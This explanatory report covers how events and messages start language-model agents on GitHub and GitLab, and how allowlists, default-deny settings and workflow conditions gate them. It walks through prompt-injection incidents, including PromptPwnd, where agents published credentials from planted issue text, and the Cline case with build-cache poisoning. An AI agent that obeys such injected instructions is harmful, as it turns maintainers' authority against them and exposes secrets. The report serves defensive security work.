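# Entry-point allowlists and default-deny rules for triggering language-model agents

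## How an event or a message starts an agent

A language-model agent is a program that gives a language model text and tools, then carries out the actions the model chooses. Many agents start without anyone deciding to launch them, because software reacts to an event, such as a new bug report in a code repository or a message in a chat. An entry point is any event, command or message that can start an agent or put text in front of its model. On a public project, almost anyone with an account can produce some of these events, so the people who run an agent have to decide which entry points to allow and who may use them. Software has to enforce that decision, because usually nobody is watching when a run begins. A gate is any check that determines whether an event may start the agent.

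Many such agents run on GitHub, a site where people host code and work on it together. A repository holds a project's files and their history. People report bugs and request features by opening an issue, a post with a title and a body that others can comment on. To change the code, they open a pull request, which "proposes merging code changes from one branch into another" (GitHub, *About pull requests*). People who cannot write to the repository can work in a fork, an independent copy of it. Anyone can generally fork a public repository (GitHub, *About forks*).

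An account's role determines what it may do. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* lists five roles, from read up to admin. Someone with the read role can open issues, comment, and send pull requests from a fork. Someone with write access can also push code, merge pull requests, edit other people's comments, and create the repository's automated jobs and stored passwords. Labelling an issue requires at least the role between read and write. An outsider is a person or app without write access or, for a chat agent, someone the operator has not admitted.

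The running example is a public repository with three maintainers, who have write access, and an agent that labels each new issue by type, such as bug, feature request or question. Strangers write most of the issues. The agent runs in an agentic workflow, an automated repository job that includes a language-model agent as one of its steps. GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* (2026) presents such an agent and calls its task the "hello world" of agentic workflows, after the simple program that beginners write first.

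### One run from start to finish

When a stranger opens an issue, GitHub records the event and the account that caused it, called the actor. GitHub's automation service, GitHub Actions, runs jobs in response to such events. The instructions for each job are in a workflow, a text file in a fixed directory of the repository. GitHub searches that directory for workflows whose triggers include the event and starts a run for each match. GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* specifies that, for an issue event, the workflow file must be on the default branch, the project's main line of code, so a stranger cannot change the instructions by opening an issue. A workflow can also be limited to certain kinds of issue activity. A bare entry for issues triggers a run on every kind, including edits and locks, while the labelling workflow lists only opening and reopening.

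Next, a runner starts. This is GitHub's name for a server that carries out the steps of a job in order. According to Microsoft's *Explore GitHub Actions*, each run on a GitHub-provided runner gets a fresh virtual machine. A step is either a script or an action, a reusable package that often comes from another company. An action can also supply the agent. For example, Anthropic publishes one that runs its coding agent, Claude Code, inside the job.

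The job needs credentials. A token is a string that software presents in place of a password, and GitHub creates a new one for every job. It works only on the repository that contains the workflow, and it expires when the job finishes. The workflow file can set what the token permits, such as reading or writing issues. A secret is a sensitive value, such as a key for an outside service, that someone with write access stores in the repository's settings. GitHub's *Secrets* explains that a workflow can read a secret only if its file names it. The labelling agent typically needs a key, stored as a secret, to pay for its use of the model. GitHub withholds all secrets except the job's token from runs that a fork triggers. An issue does not come from a fork, so the labelling run gets its key.

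The same is true of automation that doesn't use agents. A GitHub tutorial shows how to build a labeller without a model. It runs one command that adds the fixed label "triage" to each new issue, using a job token with permission to write to issues. The command receives only the issue's number from the issue, so the label is the same whatever a stranger writes there.

When the workflow runs an agent, the issue's title and body also enter the model's prompt, alongside the maintainers' instructions. The workflow may paste that text in at the start, or the model may fetch it through a tool. The model then requests further tool calls, such as one that adds the label "bug", and the software around it executes them. GitHub's example agent can run for up to five minutes, choose from seven labels, and post a comment explaining its choice. The model can affect the repository only through its tools,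 which have whatever authority the maintainers have given the run.

A chat agent follows a shorter version of this process. A program that is already running receives a message, which is both the triggering event and the text the model reads, and passes it to the model. The model then acts through tools, using credentials the operator supplied in advance. There may be no workflow file to match and no new machine to start.

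### What a gate has to establish

GitHub tells workflow authors to treat issue titles and pull request bodies as potentially untrusted, and to keep them out of any place where software could run them as code. A labeller that doesn't use a model can easily follow this advice, but an agent can't really do so, because it has to read strangers' text to do its job and its model may treat any text it reads as an instruction.

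Prompt injection is text written to make a model follow the writer's instructions instead of the operator's. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs and a candidate who hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. SQL injection is an older attack, in which a visitor types a database command into a web form. Developers can prevent it completely, because a database can take a visitor's input strictly as data. A language model has no such division, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Training a model to favour its operator's instructions, or marking which parts of the prompt are data, lowers the odds of a successful injection, but David C doubts that anything will remove the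 problem entirely.

A gate therefore has to check who caused an event, whose text the model will read, and what authority the run holds, not just which account is behind the event. Three ways of starting the same agent in the labelling project show that these can vary independently.

| What happens | Who caused the event | Whose text the model reads | What authority the run holds |
|---|---|---|---|
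| A stranger opens an issue | The stranger | The stranger's | The job's token and the model key |
| A maintainer calls the agent in a comment on a stranger's issue | The maintainer | The maintainer's and the stranger's | The same |
| A nightly schedule runs the agent on all unlabelled issues | Nobody at that moment | That of everyone with an unlabelled issue | The same |

Anthropic notes that GitHub attributes a scheduled run to a repository user, usually whoever last changed the schedule, even though nobody acted to start it. A gate that checked only the actor would therefore match a trusted name without checking the text. The authority is the same in all three cases because the maintainers set it in the workflow file beforehand.

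The mismatch can also arise in the simplest setup. GitHub's example starts when someone opens an issue, but the agent's instructions are to go through every open issue without a label. So a maintainer who opens an issue may start a run in which the agent reads several strangers' posts.

### Default deny

A gate usually starts with a default-deny rule, which refuses anything that nobody has expressly permitted. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists this rule among eight design principles, calls it "fail-safe defaults", and credits E. Glaser with suggesting it in 1965. The paper words it as "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion."

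Saltzer and Schroeder argue that designers of a large system will not think carefully about every object in it, so denying access is the safer default for the objects they neglect. They add that a mistake in a mechanism that grants explicit permission tends to refuse someone access, which people quickly notice, while a mistake in one that lists exclusions tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

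If the three maintainers keep an allowlist of the actors, events or commands they permit and leave one of themselves off it, that maintainer will find out the first time the agent fails to respond. If they list the events to block instead, a missing entry is harder to notice because the agent keeps working for everybody, and the gap stays open until somebody looks for it.

The argument about mistakes depends on the refused person noticing and speaking up. A maintainer will, but a stranger whose issue never gets a label may not know that there is an agent, so a gate that is too strict towards outsiders could stay that way for a long time. A more basic problem is that the labelling agent exists mostly to handle strangers' issues, so it has little to do if only text from people with write access can reach the model. GitHub's agentic workflows have a "lockdown mode" that keeps content from people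 without push access away from the agent, and issue triage is one of the rare cases where GitHub suggests that maintainers might turn it off. Saltzer and Schroeder would probably not have objected to that exception, since they offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules and wanted designers to review any departure with care.

Two more of their principles apply to what a gate checks. Complete mediation requires a check on every access, and therefore a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Least privilege gives each program only the authority its job needs. None of the eight directly addresses a program that has permission to act, takes input from someone who lacks that permission, and cannot separate its own authority from that person's.

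### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes such a program in a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory and gave it a licence to write to files there so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

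Hardy finds a problem with each obvious way to fix the compiler. Rejecting file names in other directories would stop users who had good reasons to send output there. Rejecting names in the system directory would stop any users who might have legitimate access to it. Blocking the billing file by name would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code had been correct until the staff added the licence.

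Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the licence, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that both identify a file and authorise its use. The user gives the compiler a ticket for the output file, so a user without a ticket for the billing file cannot pass that file as the output.

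A list of approved users would not have saved the billing file, since the user in the story was allowed to run the compiler.

The labelling agent is in much the same position. The stranger supplies the text of an issue, as the Tymshare user supplied a file name, and the run's token, whose powers a maintainer chose, corresponds to the licence. A stranger may open an issue but not label it, yet the agent labels it based on what the stranger wrote. The maintainers normally want this, but when the issue contains a prompt injection, the agent uses their authority on the stranger's behalf.

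How bad that is depends on what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that can only choose among seven labels and post a comment can mislabel issues and post something unpleasant. GitHub's *Under the hood* describes a much worse case, in which an agent with command-line access finds credentials on its machine and publishes them. It explains that everything in a GitHub Actions run shares one trust domain by default, so the agent can get credentials meant for other parts of the job.

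Tymshare's compiler could be repaired, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because nothing inside it reliably separates the operator's wishes from a stranger's. David C's post concludes that designers should limit what a confused model can do. It recommends a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, this rule forbids the labelling agent, since a stranger cannot apply labels. Maintainers who run one are making an exception, which they can keep small by permitting only a short list of labels.

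### Three designs

A model-reachable path is a route by which an event, or text that someone wrote, reaches the model without a gate stopping it. Gates exist to control these paths, and designers have used them in three ways.

An **opt-in setting** is off by default, and a workflow author can turn it on. For example, Anthropic's action blocks users without write access unless the workflow author has listed them in its settings.

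A **reviewed allowlist** is kept in a version-controlled file and changes only after another person approves. It applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege, in which a lock needs two keys so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open it.

**Structural refusal** is a design in which nobody can build or run the unsafe path, so the system doesn't need to check for it each time. In GitHub's *IssueOps*, for instance, the job that runs the model has no write permission, and a separate part of the workflow posts the comment.

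## Which entry points an outsider can use

An outsider cannot manually start a workflow on a public GitHub repository, but can do many of the things that trigger one. GitHub documents more than thirty kinds of event that can start a workflow, and according to GitHub's *Triggers*, the reference for its agentic workflows, all of them can be used to start agents. The table covers the ten that matter most for agents on a public repository. A writing token is a job token that can change the repository, if the workflow file or the repository's settings give it that permission.

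| Event | Who can cause it | Recorded actor | Workflow file that runs | Secrets and a writing token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `issues` | Anyone can open an issue | Whoever opened or changed the issue | Default branch | Yes |
| `issue_comment` | Anyone who can comment on an issue or pull request | The commenter | Default branch | Yes |
| `pull_request` | Anyone, from a fork | Whoever opened or updated it | The pull request's own version | Not from a fork |
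| `pull_request_target` | Anyone, from a fork, unless the new default block applies | Whoever opened or updated it | Default branch | Yes |
| `pull_request_review` | Anyone who can review | The reviewer | The pull request's own version | Not from a fork |
| `labeled`, an activity within `issues` and the pull request events | Someone with the triage role, between read and write, or higher | Whoever applied the label | As for the event it belongs to | As for the event it belongs to |
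| `workflow_run` | Anyone who can set off the workflow it follows | Not specified in the event reference | Default branch | Yes, even if the earlier workflow had neither |
| `workflow_dispatch` | Someone with write access, by hand or through a program | Whoever started it | The branch or tag they choose | Yes |
| `repository_dispatch` | A program holding a credential with write access | The credential's owner | Default branch | Yes |
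| `schedule` | The clock | Usually whoever last changed the schedule | Default branch | Yes |

GitHub also has a `label` event, which is easy to confuse with the `labeled` activity. It occurs when someone creates, edits or deletes a label in the repository's list, not when someone puts a label on an issue.

The last two columns mostly depend on where the workflow file comes from. GitHub lets a run have secrets and a token with write access when the file comes from the default branch, which outsiders cannot change. If the file comes from a fork's pull request, the outsider could have rewritten it, so GitHub withholds the secrets and makes the token read-only. A maintainer may also have to approve the run if the contributor is new.

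This rule protects the instructions in the workflow file. In an agentic workflow, a stranger's text can also act as instructions, but the rule has no special provision for that text. Access to secrets can also depend, oddly, on where the stranger comments. A comment in the main conversation of a fork's pull request triggers `issue_comment`, and the run can have secrets, but the same comment attached to a line of the proposed code triggers `pull_request_review_comment`, and the run gets none.

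The job token's default permissions depend partly on the age of the repository. According to Houwing (2026), in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*, early workflows received a token that could read and write almost everything in the repository. GitHub made the default read-only in February 2023, but only for new repositories and organisations. An older project that never changed the setting may therefore give its labelling agent far more access than labelling requires.

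An outsider can trigger `workflow_run` indirectly. Suppose a test workflow runs without secrets on a fork's pull request, and a second workflow starts when it finishes. The second workflow can have secrets, and it can download files that the first one saved. GitHub's sample code for this arrangement passes along only the pull request's number and checks that it is an integer before using it. No similar check is possible for an agent that reads a saved test log, because a log could contain almost any text.

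Outsiders cannot trigger either of the two dispatch events directly, but both accept up to 65,535 characters of input, which an outsider may have written. If a company's support site forwards customer complaints through `repository_dispatch`, GitHub records the owner of the site's credential as the actor, even though a customer wrote the text.

### Why `pull_request_target` is dangerous

GitHub added `pull_request_target` in 2020 so that, according to Houwing, maintainers could automatically label and comment on pull requests from forks. They could not do this under the ordinary `pull_request` event, because runs for those pull requests had only a read-only token.

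GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains why the event is safe as designed. The workflow file comes from the repository's default branch, as does any code the job checks out by default. The job runs nothing from the fork, so GitHub gives it secrets and a token with write access.

The risk arises when a workflow author overrides that default. Authors often want to test a contribution with secrets available, perhaps because the tests need a private package registry. They change the checkout step, which copies code onto the runner, to fetch the fork's version. Copying the code is harmless, but the next step usually builds or tests it, so the stranger's build script, dependency or configuration file runs with the project's secrets and token. This is usually called a "pwn request". Nobody has to approve the run, because the event fires automatically when someone opens, reopens or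 updates a pull request (The Hacker News, 2026).

Attackers have looked for this mistake across many projects. *GitHubに広範なサプライチェーン攻撃 500以上の不正PRで認証情報取得に成功した例も*, by the Japanese journalist 三木 (2026), describes a campaign that the security company Wiz traced back to March 11, 2026. The attackers used six accounts to send more than 500 malicious pull requests, at least 475 of them within 26 hours. Wiz put the success rate below 10%, which could still mean almost 50 successes. Most of the targeted projects had taken precautions, such as limiting the run's permissions, and were not harmed.

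GitHub has changed the defaults for the `pull_request_target` event several times since late 2025. Before the first of these changes, the workflow file came from whichever branch the pull request proposed to change. Even after maintainers fixed a flawed workflow on the default branch, an outsider could trigger the flawed version by opening a pull request against an older branch that still contained it. Since December 8, 2025, the file has always come from the default branch, according to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025).

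On June 18, 2026, GitHub (2026) released a version of its checkout action that blocks fetching a fork's pull request code under `pull_request_target`, and under `workflow_run` when a pull request event started the earlier workflow. Workflow authors can turn the block off with an option that GitHub named to look alarming in code review. GitHub applied the change to older supported versions in July, but workflows that pin an exact version have to upgrade. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* adds that version 1 does not get the change. The block covers only GitHub's own checkout action, so a workflow author can still download the same code with another command and run it.

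The newest change applies default deny to the `pull_request_target` event itself. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) set December 2, 2026, instead of the original November 2, as the date when GitHub would start blocking the event in all public repositories unless a policy expressly allows it. Private repositories are exempt, and administrators can allow the event for particular workflow files. GitHub scheduled two trial blocks of two hours each before the new date so that maintainers could see which workflows would stop.

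`pull_request_target` is risky for a job that runs an agent, even if the job never fetches the fork's code. GitHub justifies the original design on the grounds that only trusted code runs, but an agent reviewing a pull request reads its title, description and proposed changes, and any of these may steer it while the job holds secrets and a token. The default block prevents this by keeping the job from starting, but the checkout change does not, because the title and description still arrive with the event.

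Maintainers keep using `pull_request_target` to label and sort contributions from forks, post authenticated test results, and produce coverage reports that depend on a private registry. Those who run an agent have another reason to use it, because a run that reviews a stranger's contribution under plain `pull_request` won't have the model key. They can move the agent to `workflow_run` or `issue_comment`, but the risk remains because those runs can also have secrets.

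GitHub's guidance on the event is not entirely consistent. GitHub tells authors to avoid it if they need to build or run a pull request's code, but in the June announcement it said the event exists to allow access to such code with elevated trust. The stricter advice is the better starting point for an agent, but it isn't enough, because reading alone can be harmful.

The December block also leaves `issues` and `issue_comment` unchanged. The labelling agent in the running example starts from `issues`, so the block does not affect it.

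### Direct and indirect entry

In direct entry, the workflow pastes text from the event into the prompt before the agent starts. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified example from the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The repository's issue-labelling workflow puts the title and body of each new issue into the prompt, alongside the maintainers' request to choose labels.

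Contributors choose branch names and write commit messages, as well as titles, bodies and comments. An author who passes the whole event record to the prompt as a single value includes every text field in it, even ones they never considered.

In indirect entry, the agent fetches the text while it runs, for example by using a tool to open an issue thread or read a proposed change. The model receives the same words either way, but direct and indirect entry need different checks. A reviewer can usually find direct entry by reading the workflow file, because the event fields appear there by name. Wang and colleagues built an analyser that does this automatically, following event fields into prompts across thousands of workflows.

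Indirect entry is harder to see in advance. The workflow file may contain no instruction more specific than to look at open issues, so what the agent reads depends on its tools and on what people have posted by then. A gate that runs before the agent starts cannot check text the agent hasn't yet chosen to read. Maintainers need to add a control at the tool, such as a filter on who wrote each item, or restrict what the agent can do after reading it.

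An agent can receive some text directly and retrieve more during the same run. A labeller, for example, may receive a new issue and then search older issues for duplicates, so a gate on the new issue's author covers only part of what the model reads.

### A nightly summary of open issues

Suppose the three maintainers add a job that summarises all open issues at 2 a.m. every night, and a gate that requires the actor to have write access.

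When the scheduled run starts, the gate looks up the maintainer named in the schedule, finds that they have write access and lets the job continue. The agent then lists and reads the open issues. If strangers wrote 35 of 40 issues, their text reaches the model even though they didn't trigger the run and the gate never checked them.

The recorded name can also be misleading. GitHub notes that someone who changes a repository's default branch can become the actor for its scheduled runs. In most organisations, removing a person does not stop scheduled workflows under their name. A gate that checks names against an old allowlist could therefore pass a run because it carries the name of someone who left months ago.

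A schedule also gives a stranger's text more chances to influence the agent. A labeller that starts when someone opens an issue normally reads that issue once, while the nightly job rereads it every night until someone closes it. Since one summary covers all the issues, an injection in one might also change how the agent describes the others.

Filtering out strangers' text would close the path, but it would also remove 35 of the 40 issues from the summary. It is probably more practical to leave the path open and limit what the run can do. The job needs only to read issues and publish one summary, so it doesn't need permission to change code or any secrets beyond the model key.

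### A test for model-reachable paths

Maintainers can check any workflow for a model-reachable path with a test in three parts. Text from outsiders has such a path when all of these are true:

1. An outsider can cause the event, or can write text that the run will read.
2. That text reaches the prompt, by direct or indirect entry.
3. No gate on the way rejects the outsider.

The test has the same structure as taint analysis, which tracks untrusted data through a program from where it enters to where it could do damage. Wang and colleagues report a flaw only if untrusted data can reach a sensitive point and no effective gate blocks it. They don't count an allowlist containing the wildcard "*", which permits everyone, as an effective gate. They also don't count a prompt instruction to ignore injections, because it is part of the same text that the attacker is trying to influence.

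For indirect entry, the gate has to check who wrote the text and reject outsiders. Checking who triggered the event is enough only when that person also wrote the text, so the nightly summary fails the test despite its gate.

The test is about text, and an event can start a model without supplying any. GitHub's `watch` event, for example, occurs when someone stars (bookmarks) a repository. If the maintainers started an agent from that event and gave it only their own text to read, a stranger could run up their model bill but could not inject anything.

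Three versions of the labelling agent give different results.

**Open to everyone.** The agent runs when someone opens an issue, the workflow pastes the issue's title and body into the prompt, and the allowlist is a wildcard, so any stranger can trigger the agent and put text in its prompt. Wang and colleagues found this combination in the Codex example, where the agent returns its chosen labels and a separate job applies them. They point out that the stranger can influence that second job through the agent's answer. Maintainers who keep this setup so that strangers' issues get labels are relying on the limits on what the run can do.

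In this setup, opening an issue triggers the agent and the workflow pastes the issue's text into the prompt, but the gate requires the actor to have write access. When an outsider opens an issue, the job stops before the model starts. When a maintainer opens one, the prompt contains only the maintainer's text. Outsiders therefore can't get text to the model, provided the agent can't fetch other issues, but the agent also doesn't label their issues. If the workflow file lists `issues` without limiting it to the `opened` activity type, the workflow also runs when a maintainer pins or closes an outsider's issue. The maintainer is then the actor, so the gate allows the run and the outsider's text reaches the model.

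**Maintainer's label.** The agent runs only after a maintainer has read an issue and labeled it "ready for agent". The workflow then pastes the issue's title and body into the prompt as they stood when the label was added. An outsider's text can therefore reach the prompt, but only after a maintainer admits it. Wang and colleagues count this kind of label as a gate, so there is no ungated path, although the protection depends on how carefully the maintainer reads the issue. If the agent can also fetch the issue's comments, there is an ungated path, because an outsider may have added a comment after the maintainer looked.

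### Triggers on GitLab

GitLab, a rival code-hosting platform, also lets events start agents. It calls a multi-step agent job a flow. GitLab (2026) announced in October that teams can start flows through triggers, from the command line, in its own chat, or from Slack. It says flows run under the same identity and policy wherever someone starts them.

A shared identity makes it easier to apply one rule to every way of starting a flow, but it doesn't show who wrote the issue or message that the agent then reads. The same three-part test therefore applies on GitLab.

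## Settings that say who may start the agent

By default, only people with write access can start Anthropic's and OpenAI's actions and GitHub's agentic workflows, though a workflow author can change this setting. Google's action, run-gemini-cli, originally had no such restriction, so workflow authors had to write their own conditions in the workflow file.

### From event to decision

Anthropic's and OpenAI's actions decide in much the same way. Simplified, the procedure is:

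1. Read the actor from the event record.
2. Test whether the actor is a bot, meaning an account that software operates. If it is, run the agent only if the list of permitted bots includes it.
3. If the actor is a person, look up their permission on the repository. If they have write access or higher, run the agent.
4. If they have less, consult the list of exceptions. If it contains their name or a wildcard, run the agent.
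5. Otherwise, stop before the model starts.

Anthropic documents two checks, one for write access and one for a human actor, and the run fails if either rejects the actor. The write-access check applies to issue and pull request events. Scheduled runs skip it because no user authored the event, but the human-actor check still applies, so a schedule last edited by a bot fails unless that bot is on the allowlist.

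In the labelling project, a stranger's new issue stops at step 5 and a maintainer's passes at step 3, and none of the steps checks the issue's text.

If the workflow file for Anthropic's action contains no prompt, the agent responds only when someone uses a trigger phrase, "@claude" by default. A labeller's workflow file has a prompt, so the labeller starts on every matching event, and the two checks are the only restrictions that the action itself applies.

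### What an empty list, a name and a wildcard do

The two actions have four lists between them, and the same value doesn't always have the same effect.

| Setting | Left empty | With a name | With a wildcard |
|---|---|---|---|
| `allowed_non_write_users` (Anthropic) | Only people with write access | That person as well | Everyone |
| `allowed_bots` (Anthropic) | No bots | That bot, whatever its permissions | Every bot, including one an outsider made |
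| `allow-users` (OpenAI) | Only people with write access | That person as well | Everyone |
| `allow-bot-users` (OpenAI) | No additional bots | That bot | Not supported |

In August 2025, the security page for Anthropic's action, *Security* (2025), stated that only users with write access could trigger the action and that bots could not trigger it at all. By October, Anthropic had added settings for both exceptions and labelled the one for outsiders "RISKY".

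`allowed_non_write_users` works only if the author also supplies a GitHub token. Otherwise the action would use the token of Anthropic's GitHub app, which can change code. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Security* tells authors to supply the job's own short-lived token rather than a personal access token, because a personal access token stays the same from run to run and an attacker might recover it piece by piece.

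The wildcard "*" permits every bot, so an author who enters it to admit a few familiar bots also admits any GitHub app that a stranger writes. Anyone can create an app, and it can open issues on a public repository without anyone installing it there. Anthropic does not check the repository permissions of permitted bots.

OpenAI has been stricter about bots. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* documents a switch, `allow-bots`, that is off by default and admits GitHub's own automation account. Authors have to list any other bot by name. In October 2025 OpenAI still described the switch as covering GitHub apps and bot accounts in general. The wildcard still works for people, however. OpenAI's *Security* warns that strangers may then use up the project's paid model quota on their own work, and gives the example of a sudden influx of issues about mining Bitcoin in an unrelated repository.

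In GitHub's agentic workflows, the `roles` and `bots` settings go in the same block as the triggers, according to GitHub's *Frontmatter Reference*. By default, `roles` admits people with the admin, maintainer or write role, and the value `all` admits everyone. The `bots` setting lists automated accounts to allow as exceptions. The `skip-roles` setting skips the run for people who hold a listed role. A project could use it for an agent that greets newcomers and ignores maintainers, but it would also have to open `roles` to newcomers, because the default excludes them.

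The triage agent that GitHub published as a starter example has no `roles` line in its settings, so on a public repository the default should stop it from running on strangers' issues. Maintainers who want those issues labelled have to add a `roles` line that lets strangers trigger the agent.

An empty list can also block people who should have access. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) fixed a flaw that had let some bots past the check, and a Linux kernel testing project then found that its AI code reviews had stopped. The project had never listed its bots and had unknowingly relied on the flaw. It added the list four days after Anthropic merged the fix, which fits Saltzer and Schroeder's prediction that people would quickly notice this sort of mistake.

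### Gates that authors write by hand

A workflow's author can also put a condition in the workflow file, which GitHub evaluates before starting the job. The condition usually checks `author_association`, a value that GitHub attaches to each issue, comment and pull request to describe its author's relationship to the repository. It typically accepts OWNER, MEMBER (of the organisation that owns the repository) and COLLABORATOR (someone the owners have invited).

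Projects using run-gemini-cli controlled access mainly through the workflow that runs it. The action's documentation, as copied in January 2026 by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists 19 inputs, none of which determines who may start the action. Google supplied an example workflow to restrict access. The copy used by Flutter, Google's toolkit for building apps, accepts comments only from owners, members and collaborators, and rejects pull requests from forks. But Google's guide to the workflow explains that the example sends each newly opened issue straight to the triage agent. This is presumably deliberate, because strangers open most of the issues that need triage.

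A condition in the file works with any agent, is visible to anyone who reads the file, and refuses an event without using a runner. It can also test who wrote the text, which a check on the actor can't. For example, a condition that tests an issue's `author_association` would refuse the run when a maintainer pins or closes a stranger's issue, because that field still describes the stranger.

However, the value describes a relationship, not a permission. An organisation's member or an invited collaborator may have only read access to a particular repository. In OpenWrt's *Claude Code Review*, a workflow from a router operating system project, a comment says the condition admits "users with write access", but the condition tests for the three associations. The people with write access and the people with one of these associations may be the same in a small project, but the two groups could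 differ by hundreds in a large organisation.

The bigger weakness of a hand-written condition is that authors have to remember it in every file. Elastic's *Security considerations* recommends it for all issue and comment events, but if an author leaves it out, nothing stops the job from starting. In June 2026, DevVaibhav07 (2026) proposed adding the missing condition to three agentic workflows that any GitHub user could start. Another workflow in the same repository already had it. An opt-in setting, by contrast, denies access by default, so the agent stays blocked if an author forgets it.

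Authors can make the same mistake with Anthropic's software by choosing claude-code-base-action, a lower-level version that, according to Anthropic, doesn't check the actor's permissions.

In April 2026 Google began requiring workflow authors to declare that their workspace is trusted. *Gemini-CLI Specific GitHub Actions (GHA) Trust Guidance* tells them to decide whether their workflow handles trusted or untrusted data. If all the data comes from trusted collaborators, they can set a variable that marks the workspace as trusted. If some comes from strangers, they should cut the token's permissions and the list of tools before setting the same variable to the same value. The variable records that an author has made a decision, but software can't tell from it whether they restricted the token and tools. It also doesn't affect who may start the agent.

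Fewer people can now use run-gemini-cli. Lyalin and Mullen (2026) announced in *An important update* that Google would stop serving Gemini CLI to free users and individual subscribers on June 18, 2026. Enterprise customers and anyone with a paid key can still use it.

### How one line undoes the default

Anthropic's own example for issue triage overrode the protective default. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) reports that the example set `allowed_non_write_users` to the wildcard, which lets any user start the agent. A comment in the file correctly explained that triage needs this setting if people without write access create issues. Many projects copied the file, including the setting, according to The Hacker News (2026).

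Anthropic's documentation said at the time that the setting was suitable only for workflows with very limited permissions, and gave issue labelling as an example. RyotaK found three problems even in that recommended case:

- Permission to write to issues also allows a run to edit or delete existing ones, including those that maintainers wrote.
- The run needs the project's Anthropic key, which is itself worth stealing.
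- The action published a summary of each run on a page that anyone could read, so a successful injection could put a secret there.

RyotaK reported this to Anthropic on January 17, 2026. Anthropic turned the public summary off by default and restricted a command that the agent could have used to send data elsewhere. When an author opens the setting, the action now tries to remove secrets from the environment of any program the agent starts. Anthropic calls this a best effort that reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. Authors can also limit how often the agent may call a given script, so a labeller could be limited to two label changes per run.

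The warnings have become more prominent too. Anthropic's input table, where authors look up the setting's syntax, marks it "RISKY", and in March 2026 Anthropic added a warning about the wildcard for bots. Some tools now flag the open setting during review. For example, sisaku-security has a rule for this, *AI Action Unrestricted Trigger Rule*, and Anthropic added an automatic comment in *Add non-write users check workflow* (OctavianGuzu, 2026).

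A January 13, 2026 edit to Anthropic's *Security* describes a stricter check that made the action stop with an error if an author used the wildcard without a second input confirming the choice. The edit lists the problem as low severity. Neither the June version of the page nor Anthropic's current documentation mentions that input, so one line still seems to be enough to enable the wildcard.

The flag might not have helped much, because the same edit added the confirmation to Anthropic's example workflows. People who copied an example would have copied the confirmation along with the wildcard. A flag like this mainly slows down authors who write the line themselves. A safer example, such as one that gives the agent a single labelling tool, would probably protect more projects.

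### PromptPwnd

In December 2025, Daelman's *PromptPwnd* described a pattern in which a workflow puts untrusted text into an agent's prompt and the agent then uses privileged tools on behalf of whoever wrote the text. Daelman works at Aikido, which sells security scanning and gave the pattern its name.

The main case was Google's own repository for Gemini CLI, which used run-gemini-cli to triage new issues. The workflow put each issue's title and body into the prompt. The agent could view, edit and comment on issues, and its job had access to a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a job token that could write to the repository. Aikido tested the workflow in a private copy with test credentials. Its researchers opened an issue with hidden instructions, and the agent published the credentials in that issue.

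The workflow did not check who had opened an issue. To defend against an older attack, it passed the issue's title and body through environment variables, which keeps the shell (the program that runs typed commands) from executing a stranger's text. But the model still read that text and followed it. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report.

Daelman also examined the opt-in settings. In Aikido's tests of Anthropic's action with the wildcard, an attacker who could trigger the workflow could almost always obtain a privileged GitHub token, even when the attacker's text was not in the prompt and the agent fetched it later with a tool. OpenAI's action was vulnerable only if the workflow's author made two mistakes, opening `allow-users` to everyone and changing a separate safety setting that by default removes the agent's administrator rights on the runner.

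Aikido found the pattern at at least five Fortune 500 companies. That number is hard to interpret, because Daelman says Aikido had confirmed exploits for only some of the workflows, and some of the others could be triggered only by collaborators. The Gemini CLI result is much stronger evidence, since Aikido demonstrated the whole attack path and Google accepted the report.

*My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026) reported in May that, even after the fix, an outsider could have taken over Google's Gemini CLI repository, which had over 101,000 stars, by opening a public issue. This time a flaw in Gemini CLI itself let the attacker bypass its limits on tools. A project that lets anyone start the agent relies on those limits. Google's advisory announced stricter handling of workspace trust and permitted tools. The vulnerability database OSV republished it as *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026),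 with the maximum severity score of 10.

### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with more than five million installs. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers added a workflow that used Anthropic's action to triage new issues. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the workflow combined the wildcard with shell access. Any GitHub user could therefore open an issue and have its text read by an agent that could run commands.

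The maintainers had limited the triage job's permissions. Its token could read the code and write to issues but not change the code, and the workflow gave the agent only one secret, the Anthropic key. But they missed the build cache, a store of files that jobs keep to save time. GitHub lets any workflow in a repository use the cache, even if the workflow's file never mentions it, and the triage job shared a section of it with the job that published Cline's nightly test releases. An outsider who took control of the triage agent could leave altered files there, and the nightly job would later load them while holding the publishing credentials.

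The security researcher Adnan Khan discovered this in late December. In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) describes tests in a copy of the repository in which the model, Claude Opus 4.5, obeyed a planted instruction every time. Khan also found that separating nightly releases from production releases gave little protection, because the nightly credentials could publish production versions too.

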